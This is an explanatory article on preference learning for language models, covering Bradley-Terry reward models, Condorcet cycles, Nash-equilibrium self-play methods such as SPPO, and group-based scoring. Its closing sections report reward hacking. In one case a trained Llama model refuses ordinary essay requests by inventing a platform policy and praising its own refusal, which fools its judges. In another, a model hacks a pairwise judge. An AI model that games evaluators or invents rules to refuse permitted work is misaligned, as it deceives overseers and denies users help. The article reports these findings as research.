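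Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They acknowledge that an agent sometimes needs to punish uncooperative behaviour, so developers would need tests that distinguish such punishment from spite. They warn that competitors might offer worse deals to an AI system that seemed less spiteful, although they expect this effect to be small.

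Their case rests on argument, with little direct evidence from trained models. Results from Go or StarCraft can't settle the question, because harming the opponent is the task in a zero-sum game. A better test would be to train the same agents in a game where both could gain, once on their own payoffs and once on relative payoffs, and then observe how they treat new partners under a new reward. Such experiments are rare, and none seem to use language models. In sales or elections, a model might also gain an advantage by deceiving its audience, without harming its rival directly.

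In one of the few related experiments, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019, *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*) studied a repeated game in which two players do badly if they both go for the better prize. They reduced a learner's reward based on how it compared with the other's, and report that this helped the learners coordinate. This may be because taking turns avoids a penalty for getting less than the other player, whereas in the duopoly, a firm is also rewarded for getting more than its rival.

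Selection doesn't always favour spite either. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated evolution among learning rules, with long-run payoffs determining which rules spread. In most of the classical two-player games studied, purely selfish learning was unstable, and selection favoured rules that also gave weight to fairness or the other player's payoff. In a repeated game the other player can learn too, so a rule that makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner can earn more in the long run than a purely selfish one.

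## Preference models: turning pairwise choices into a single score

Unlike a firm's profit, the quality of a chatbot's answer can't be measured on its own, so developers ask people or AI judges to choose between answers, then calculate a score from the choices. That score depends on which answers the judges compared, and some patterns of choices can't be represented correctly by any score.

### From choices to a score

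In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and labellers pick the better answer in each pair. Developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a labeller prefers one to the other.

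Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Each choice raises the winning answer's score and lowers the losing answer's, and the scores change more when the lower-scored answer wins. This is in effect the Elo update, applied to answers instead of players.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model's policy π to maximise

average r(x, y) − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

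The KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting policy, π_ref, and τ sets the size of the penalty. For a single prompt, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(x, y)/τ). When τ is small, a slightly higher score makes an answer much more probable.

The reward in this last step is absolute, meaning that an answer's score doesn't depend on what else the model writes. This removes the non-stationarity of self-play. But the reward model learned its scores from comparisons, so the answers used in those comparisons still affect what the language model learns.

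### Five labellers and three answers

Suppose five labellers rank three answers from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others, in both cases by three votes to two. Yet if the labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

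| Pair | Votes | Actual share for the first answer | Share predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 3–2 | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 5–0 | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can reproduce all three results. As with Elo ratings, the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. B has seven wins, A has six and C has two, so B gets the highest score. B leads because it beats the weak answer C decisively. If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and τ is 0.1, the best policy gives B about 95% of the time and A about 5%, although most labellers prefer A to B.

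The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, gives the same order. With two points for each first place and one for each second, B gets seven points, A six and C two. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the fitted scores always put the answers in Borda order if developers draw pairs uniformly at random, have unlimited data and use a reward model that can assign any scores. They define an answer's Borda count as its average chance of beating the other answers. The orders agree because a higher score means more predicted wins against the same pool, and the fit matches predicted wins to actual ones.

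B is a defensible choice, since every labeller ranks it first or second while two rank A last. C's effect on the result is harder to justify, because A would lead if C were removed from the pool, even though no labeller ranks C first.

The order also depends on how often labellers compare each pair. If they compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A and B would tie at 1.39. If they compared A with B three times as often, A would lead by 1.45 to 1.33. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows more generally that when preferences are close to even, the fitted scores are a compromise between the pairwise results, weighted by each pair's share of the comparisons. Two developers could therefore ask the same labellers about the same answers and still train their models to favour different answers, because they compared some pairs more often than others.

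### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two answers shows which one a labeller prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. If, for example, 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from an answer about the grant and 20% gain ten, the answer raises the average benefit by 1.2 units per user but loses 80% of its comparisons.

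The user's income here is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning information that affects the choice but isn't given to the reward model. The labelling instructions can also be hidden context. Labellers for one part of a public Anthropic dataset chose the more helpful answer, while labellers for the other part chose the less harmful one. Developers who combine the two parts train a single score on both standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, and the range was wide where the two standards conflicted. Penalising wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

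Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the five-labeller example, the three who prefer A could pretend to rank B last. A would then win with six Borda points to C's five and B's four.

Xing shows that a fitted score can rank two answers in the wrong order even if all labellers would agree on the right order after careful thought. Suppose A is the best answer and C the worst. A's advantage is hard to notice, such as accuracy that takes time to check, so labellers choose A over B only 60% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. B's advantage over C is obvious, such as clearer writing, so they choose B over C 88% of the time. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but the fitted scores put B above A. More votes of the same kind would not fix this. A 60% result can mean that two answers are nearly equal or that labellers often miss a large difference,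 and Xing proves that it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

### When no score matches the majority

In the five-labeller example, scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C would agree with every majority, but the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't rank the answers in that order. When the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, no score can agree with all of them. Suppose a third of labellers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A matching score would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A, which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score in this case.

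Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (accepted by the Annals of Statistics) that, if there are no exact ties, a score that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that follow that ranking will work.

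Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is if each of at least three labellers independently draws a ranking of n answers at random. When all rankings are equally likely, they prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 very quickly as answers multiply.

With three labellers, any particular three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18, or about 6%. Thirty answers contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance that at least one is cyclic is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 150 answers, it is 94%. The chance of a cycle anywhere among the answers is higher still, because overlapping groups can also be cyclic.

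The theorem also holds when some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and a labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The weights have to stay between fixed limits as the number of answers grows.

A single cycle is enough for the theorem, even one among poor answers that a trained model would almost never give. Liu and colleagues also prove a result that is more relevant to training because it concerns the best answer. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three labellers.

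Both results depend on rankings being quite random. For example, if the largest weight is ten times the smallest, each labeller still prefers the worst answer to the best in one out of eleven comparisons. Because the weights lie between fixed limits, a long list must also contain many answers that are almost equally good. Real labellers probably agree more than this, at least about which answers are nonsense.

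### How often human preferences are cyclic

Elections provide the largest body of evidence. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-ballot elections in the United States, 1,056 of 1,070 in Scotland and all 328 in Australia. The US elections averaged five candidates. If voters ranked five candidates at random, about a quarter of large elections would have no Condorcet winner.

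Small groups choosing among many options resemble labellers more closely, and they produce a Condorcet winner less often. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, of which only 74% had a Condorcet winner. Those that did had an average of nine options and 33 ballots. Some of the others may have lacked a winner because of ties, which are more likely with so few ballots. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a winner in 86% of its sets of rankings, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. Even when there is a Condorcet winner, the options below it can form a cycle.

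Human votes on chatbots are also partly ordered and partly inconsistent. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the results violated stricter forms of transitivity. Xing also studied Arena votes and found a cyclic part larger than sampling noise would explain. These findings are compatible because results can have a clear winner and still be partly cyclic. Both concern whole models over many prompts, so they provide little evidence about cycles among answers to a single prompt. Direct evidence on such cycles is scarce because a typical prompt has only a few answers and few labels for each pair.

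### How often AI judges are cyclic

Developers also train reward models on the choices of AI judges. Liu and colleagues assume that each labeller is consistent, but a single AI judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

In the AlpacaEval experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23% regardless of the gap, barely better than the 25% expected from a judge choosing at random. When GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were averaged across instructions, the cycles disappeared, but the rankings still depended on which model was the baseline, so Xu and colleagues also compared every pair of models. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to those results raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's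 from 95.0% to 96.4%.

Both of those judges are now old. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four newer ones compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic. But eight summaries form 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. As in the theorem, cycles can be rare among triples and still common among larger sets of answers. The cycles may also do little harm. When Gupta and Kumar removed them by reversing as few judgments as possible, the resulting rankings agreed with human rankings no better overall than rankings by simple win rate did.

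Some much higher figures come from a different measure. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers in any cyclic group. Suppose a judge ranks ten answers consistently except that it prefers the last to the first. Only 8 of the 120 triples (7%) are cyclic, but all ten answers belong to one cyclic group, so this measure gives 100%. Yu and colleagues also removed the judgments that caused cycles, about a fifth of the data, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. Its non-transitivity fell from 64% to 51%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

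In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran the most direct test of whether one score could explain a model's choices. They asked seven open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose repeatedly between jokes, between people to sacrifice in a road accident, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life. If each option has one score and the choices add independent noise, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The five labellers' choices contain no cycle but still fail this condition, because B beats C every time and A beats C only 60% of the time.

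In nearly every case, the models' choices violated the condition by more than noise could explain. Violations remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, produced a strict cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent, much as a population of voters does. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices on unseen pairs better than a single score did. The same analysis split people's answers to the accident dilemmas into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. But mixing can't explain every violation, since a single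 ranking was the best fit for Gemma 4 on three of the four tasks. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like a mixture.

### Preference models that can represent cycles

A reward model can represent any pattern of preferences if it takes two answers together as input and predicts which one wins. But comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 predictions, whereas a model that scores each answer separately runs only eight times.

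General preference models keep the lower cost by giving each answer a list of numbers, v, instead of a single score. The log-odds that y beats y′ are

s(y, y′) = vᵀWv′

where W is a matrix that makes s(y, y′) = −s(y′, y). With two numbers per answer, this is the disc game. If three answers sit at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time.

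A disc has no room for an answer that beats everything else. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that with two numbers per answer, no answer can beat every member of a cycle. More numbers make this possible for some cycles, but for any fixed quantity of numbers there is a cycle complicated enough to prevent it. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary score:

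s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀWv′

These two parts follow Balduzzi and colleagues' division of a game into transitive and cyclic parts. If the cyclic part can change the log-odds by at most 1, an answer that scores 2 points above every member of a cycle beats each of them at least 73% of the time, however complicated the cycle is. The model also adjusts the weight of the cyclic part for each prompt.

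Huang and colleagues trained the three kinds of preference model on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, which mostly checks whether a model picks the one good answer out of four. The table gives the best average accuracy for each kind.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
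| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid beats the better alternative by only 1.23 percentage points in one case and 0.85 in the other. Removing individual design features changed the hybrid's average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, and some of the simplified versions did better than the full one. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's strength on questions with several equally valid answers, but the Llama version's lead there is 0.98 points, equivalent to one more correct item out of 102.

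It's also unclear whether the gains come from representing cycles, because a test with one good answer and three bad ones doesn't need a cyclic part. Huang and colleagues' theory requires the numbers in v to average to zero, but they found that the average wasn't zero, and they accept that the cyclic part may have learned some ordinary differences in quality. The clearest evidence for the design comes from artificial data with a deliberate cycle and one answer that beat all the others. On that data, the hybrid learned faster than the general preference model and became more accurate.

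### Training on the hybrid score

A language model can't simply maximise a preference that depends on the rival answer. Huang and colleagues instead use multiplicative weights, with each answer's payoff equal to its estimated chance of beating the model's own current answers, an approach that aims for an equilibrium of preferences. Their version, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, changes the preference score from round to round:

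sₜ = (1 + λ/√t) × transitive part + (1 − λ/√t) × cyclic part

With λ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, the cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. The model therefore learns the broad ranking of answers before the cyclic details. Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy over T rounds approaches the Nash equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. As in rock-paper-scissors, this result applies to the average policy, but the experiments test individual checkpoints from the first few rounds.

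The gains in the final chatbots were larger than those in the preference models. With preference models built on Gemma-2B, the full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. With a fixed preference score, the general preference model won 42.1% and Bradley-Terry won 40.9%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, changing the score between rounds raised the hybrid's win rate by 1.75 points, to 44.75%. But with the preference model built on Llama, the fixed hybrid score did better than the changing one on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, after two rounds of training.

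In a further experiment with a larger chatbot, Gemma-2-9B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 38.4% before training to 48.8% with Bradley-Terry and 52.2% with the full hybrid method. Bradley-Terry alone therefore achieved about three quarters of the hybrid's improvement. GPT models judged all of these tests, and Huang and colleagues report checks that support those judgments. However, AlpacaEval compares every chatbot with the same baseline, so the size of the hybrid's advantage could change with a different opponent.

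## Language models rewarded for beating their own other answers

Scores fitted to people's choices can rank the majority's favourite answer second, and no set of scores can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Developers can avoid these problems by rewarding a language model whenever a judge prefers its answer to another answer from the same model. Some methods treat this as a game that the model plays against itself and look for the equilibrium. Others compare a small group of answers to one prompt and reinforce those that beat the rest.

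### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training for the equilibrium. Two policies, π and π′, answer the same prompt x. A preference model reads both answers and estimates the chance that people would prefer the first. If P(π ≻ π′ | x) is π's average chance of winning, the goal is

max over π, min over π′ of the average over prompts of P(π ≻ π′ | x)

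The inner step picks the opponent that does best against π, and the outer step picks the π that does best against its strongest opponent. The players' chances of winning add up to one and both can use any policy, so the value of the game is one half. A policy that solves the game wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy, so its exploitability is zero.

Munos and colleagues also penalize each player, with strength τ, for moving away from the starting model. As in ordinary RLHF, this discourages the model from drifting towards strange answers that exploit the judge's errors, but it also changes the equilibrium.

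### One round of self-play

Multiplicative weights, the update from rock-paper-scissors, also works here, with answers in place of moves:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) e^(η P(y ≻ πₜ | x))

An answer's payoff is its chance of beating an answer the model currently gives. For example, take the five labellers who prefer A to B and A to C by three votes to two, and B to C unanimously. The Bradley-Terry fit put B first. Suppose the model starts equally likely to give each answer and η is 5.

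| Updates | A | B | C | A's win rate against the current policy | B's win rate against the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57% | 63% |
| 1 | 38% | 52% | 10% | 56% | 51% |
| 2 | 47% | 51% | 2% | 55% | 46% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 53% | 43% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 40% |

The first update favours B, because B always beats C and C makes up a third of the model's answers. Once C's share is below 20%, A has the higher payoff and training moves the model towards A. B's reward falls from 63% to 40%, although the answer hasn't changed. Population-dependence helps here because the bad answer C loses its influence as the model stops giving it, whereas in the Bradley-Terry fit C keeps its influence for as long as it stays in the data.

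A language model can't apply this formula exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible answer. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Probabilistic Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced an approximation called SPPO. In each round, the model writes several answers to every prompt, usually five. A small judge compares them, which gives an estimate P̂ of each answer's win rate. Training then adjusts the model so that

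log(new probability / old probability) ≈ η (P̂ − ½)

With η = 1, an answer that wins 70% of its comparisons has a target of 0.7 − ½ = 0.2, so training pushes its probability toward e^0.2, or about 1.22, times its current value. The ½ is there because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Wu and colleagues write that Swamy and colleagues proposed a more general version earlier in 2024 and tested it on robotic and game tasks. That version used standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are harder to run stably on large language models.

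On AlpacaEval 2.0, three rounds of SPPO raised the length-corrected win rate of a small model, Mistral-7B, against GPT-4 Turbo from 17.1% to 28.5%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model but still assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. With repeated rounds of DPO and the same judge, the win rate peaked at 24.2% in the second round and then declined.

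### What the equilibrium guarantees

If one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium without a penalty gives that answer every time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't require accurate estimates of the size of each majority. The guarantee holds as long as the reward for winning a majority is at least as high as the reward for a tie, and the reward for losing one is lower than for a tie. It therefore still holds if a judge reports 90% support when the true figure is 55%, but may fail if the judge reports 45%.

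When majority preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture of answers. Suppose 40% of labellers rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. At equilibrium, the model gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and every answer wins half of its comparisons against this mixture. Bradley-Terry scores would put B first, so a model that simply maximised them would always give B, which loses to A 65% of the time.

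The equilibrium leaves out any worse answers outside the cycle. Shi and colleagues describe this using the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside the group. When there are no ties, the equilibrium uses only answers from this set.

However, an equilibrium mixture doesn't represent each group in proportion to its size. If 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B and there are no other answers, the model always gives A. A designer might want it to give B 40% of the time instead. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable way of turning preferences into payoffs can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even when people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The equilibrium also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, so it wouldn't help the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

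All these guarantees apply to the judge's preferences, including its errors. If the judge mistakenly prefers one answer to every other, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time.

### Making the final model converge

The convergence proof for SPPO's idealised update covers only the average policy, as in rock-paper-scissors. The original Nash learning paper includes an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges. It trains the model against a mixture of its current and starting policies. However, it converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. In the five-labeller example, with τ = 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer equally often, the model settles at 64% A, 31% B and 5% C, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other answers.

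*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses magnetic mirror descent and periodically moves the reference policy, called the magnet, to the latest policy, much as DeepNash did in Stratego. In the example, moving the reference once raises A's share from 64% to 83%, and moving it again raises the share to 93%. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of solutions converges to the equilibrium of the original game if training solves each penalised game. In practice, it is hard to tell when a language model has reached a solution, so they move the reference after a fixed number of updates.

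*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also proves that the latest policy converges, in a setting closer to real neural networks than a table of probabilities. The paper identifies a possible stability problem in plain self-play and proposes a method, Nash Prox, designed to correct it.

It isn't clear how much cycling affects language models in practice. SPPO's experiments ran for only three rounds, while the rock-paper-scissors example took twelve updates to complete one cycle, so many published runs may be too short to show a cycle.

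### More opponents, or opponents that take turns

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that training against one opponent at a time can make a model's behaviour oscillate. In their multiplayer version, an answer's reward is its average win rate against several policies, which in the main method are past versions of the model. They trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini to judge the results.

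| Training method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.15% | 44.97% |
| DPO | 54.35% | 45.63% |
| SPPO | 55.97% | 43.89% |
| INPO, an earlier self-play method | 56.09% | 48.03% |
| Multiplayer, with past versions | 57.27% | 52.26% |

The multiplayer method did best on both tests, although its lead on AlpacaEval was small. SPPO ended slightly below the starting model on Arena-Hard.

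The practical algorithm is less like AlphaStar's league than the theory suggests. Both answers in each comparison come from the current model, and past versions are used only to measure how far the model has moved. The judge was also a reward model that scores each answer separately, so its preferences could not contain a cycle. The improvement must therefore come from something other than handling cyclic preferences, such as steadier updates.

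Players can also take turns. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) uses the economists' model of a leader and a follower. In the two-firm market, a firm that commits to making 6 units before its rival chooses is a leader. In the paper, the leader answers the prompt, and the follower sees that answer and tries to write one that the judge prefers.

In the cycle with 40%, 35% and 25% of labellers, the follower's best reply to A is C, to B is A, and to C is B. The leader should therefore choose A, which wins 40% of the time against its best reply, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. The leader can give the same answer every time, whereas a model at the Nash equilibrium has to randomise.

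A follower can also help a user who asks for another answer. Suppose the three groups of labellers are equally large and the user's favourite answer is A. Two independent samples from the Nash mixture include A 56% of the time, and three samples include it 70% of the time. If the leader picks at random and an ideal follower then replies to each previous answer, the chance of seeing A rises to 67% with two answers and 100% with three, because the follower goes through the whole cycle before repeating an answer.

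Pásztor and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to play both roles. Judged by a preference model, its first answers were about level with those of a model trained by Nash-MD, scoring 50.3%. Its second attempts scored 59.4% against the Nash-MD model and 60.5% against its own first answers. When the Nash-MD model received the same request to improve its answer, its second attempt scored only 49.3% against its first, so the gain came from training and not just from having another try.

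In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the leader and 8.8% for the starting model. But on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the follower scored 61.9% and the leader 71.7%. Training probably didn't cause most of this gap, because the starting model already scored only 59.9% in the follower's role. Still, the judge preferred the second attempts even though they followed checkable instructions less often than the first.

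### When the judge separates answers that mean the same

SPPO uses the judge's estimated win rates as exact targets, so overconfident judgments lead to large updates. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that SPPO's usual judge, PairRM, often strongly preferred one of two answers with nearly the same meaning. Training then pushes the model to favour one wording over another for no good reason.

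Their remedy reduces the target according to how similar the answers are:

adjusted win rate = ½ + (1 − S)(P̂ − ½)

A separate language model calculates S, a similarity between 0 and 1. If the judge gives an answer a 95% chance of winning but S is 0.9, the adjusted win rate is 54.5%, and the intended update is a tenth as large. S-SPPO also trains the model to keep its internal representations of the two answers distinct, so that reducing the targets doesn't make the model treat different answers as the same.

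With Llama-3-8B, SPPO's score on Arena-Hard fell from 31.0 to 29.8 between the first and third rounds, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, S-SPPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 47.5%, compared with 44.8% for SPPO. The adjusted targets alone gave 46.2%, and the change to internal representations alone gave 45.2%.

The decline that S-SPPO corrected was small and didn't appear on every test. SPPO's AlpacaEval results improved in every round, as did its Arena-Hard results with Mistral-7B. The adjustment could also do harm when a small difference matters. Two solutions to a mathematics problem might be identical except for one wrong digit, and their high similarity score would then weaken a correct judgment.

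### Scoring answers within a group

Another way to use several answers to the same prompt is to compare each one's reward with the group's average. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the GRPO formula for the advantage of answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here, r is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. GRPO makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. It also limits how far a single update can move each token's probability.

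| Rewards for four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 1.00 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

In the first row, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the only correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73. In the second row, every answer's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. The last two rows have the same advantages, even though the scores in one are thirty times as far apart as in the other. GRPO can therefore magnify noise when scores are close together.

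This normalisation alone leaves the underlying reward absolute. The reward becomes relative when each answer is instead scored by the share of the other answers it beats.

In a group of four, a judge with consistent preferences gives win rates of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, which lead to the same advantages as those in the last two rows. Comparisons therefore don't stop GRPO from magnifying small differences. They help only if the judge compares two answers more accurately than it scores each one.

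When all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, an automatic check gives them equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. Win rates still differ if a judge has to pick a winner from each pair. Each of four answers is in three comparisons, so they can't all win half, and the model always learns something from the group. Learning from these groups is useful if the winners really are better written, but if all four answers are wrong, it reinforces the most convincing wrong answer.

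### Why comparisons help in some experiments and not in others

Comparing answers with each other worked better than scoring each one separately on ArenaRL's open-ended tasks. Two 2025 papers, Pref-GRPO on image generation and Writing-Zero on creative writing, also report benefits from comparing outputs.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind got the opposite result on mathematics problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. Most of the study concerns debate, but a smaller experiment compared two ways of judging solutions. In the baseline, the judge read one solution at a time and voted several times on whether its final answer was correct. In the pairwise version, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one,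 which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0.

The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure reward hacking, which they defined as a decline in how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. The model hacked the pairwise judge faster than the baseline judge. The model learned the judge's preferences efficiently from comparisons, but the comparisons didn't help the judge recognise correct solutions.

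This experiment was preliminary. It had no separate validation problems, and Kenton and colleagues didn't examine the winning solutions in detail. They did use the same total number of judgments in both versions, so the pairwise judge wasn't at a disadvantage in that respect.

The results may differ because the judge had to answer different questions. When two solutions to a mathematics problem are both right or both wrong, a choice between them can't be based on correctness. If the model solves 70% of problems, at most 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one. In the other 58% or more, the reward has to depend on something else, such as how confident or tidy a solution looks, whereas a reliable judge of single solutions would give both the same reward. In creative writing or trip planning, two answers are seldom equally good, and presentation may be part of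 what the designer wants.

The experiments also tested comparison against different alternatives. ArenaRL's judge gave scores on a fine scale, and these bunched together as the model improved. The DeepMind judge gave repeated yes-or-no verdicts on a question with a definite answer, so comparisons had fewer problems to fix.

Finally, hacking is easier to detect in mathematics than in open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. Researchers usually measure success on open-ended tasks by asking people or another AI judge which answers they prefer. If a trick fools both the training judge and the test judge, it looks like an improvement. This doesn't show that such tricks produced the gains in ArenaRL or similar work, but a higher win rate can't rule them out.

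### Tricks that win with several judges

Liu and colleagues show how a trick that works on one judge can also work on another. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and used its judgments to train smaller judges. Some of these gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then used each small judge to reward other models during training, and used gpt-oss-120b to assess the results.

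The judges in the main experiments scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 9, so their rewards were absolute. Models trained with the immediate judges eventually received close to the maximum reward, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. For models trained with the reasoning judges, both the reward and the gpt-oss-120b score rose. The judges' accuracy on a fixed test didn't predict this difference, since the largest immediate judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the smallest reasoning judge in the main experiments.

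When the researchers read answers from one of the most successful models, Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to cheat. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused on the grounds that platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then invented a policy that banned this exact request and added a note praising its own refusal. The model used this strategy in all 100 or so answers the researchers inspected. They rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times, but it still didn't detect the trick.

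The trick also worked in comparisons. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the cheating model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5. So a model can learn to win comparisons dishonestly without being trained on a relative reward.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues used a relative reward. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was the fraction of the other seven that it beat. This took about six times as long as training on single scores. As with single scores, the model trained with an immediate judge did worse when judged by gpt-oss-120b, and the one trained with a reasoning judge did well by cheating.

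| Llama-3.1-8B trained with | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoning judge that scored answers singly | 89.6% | 39.1% |
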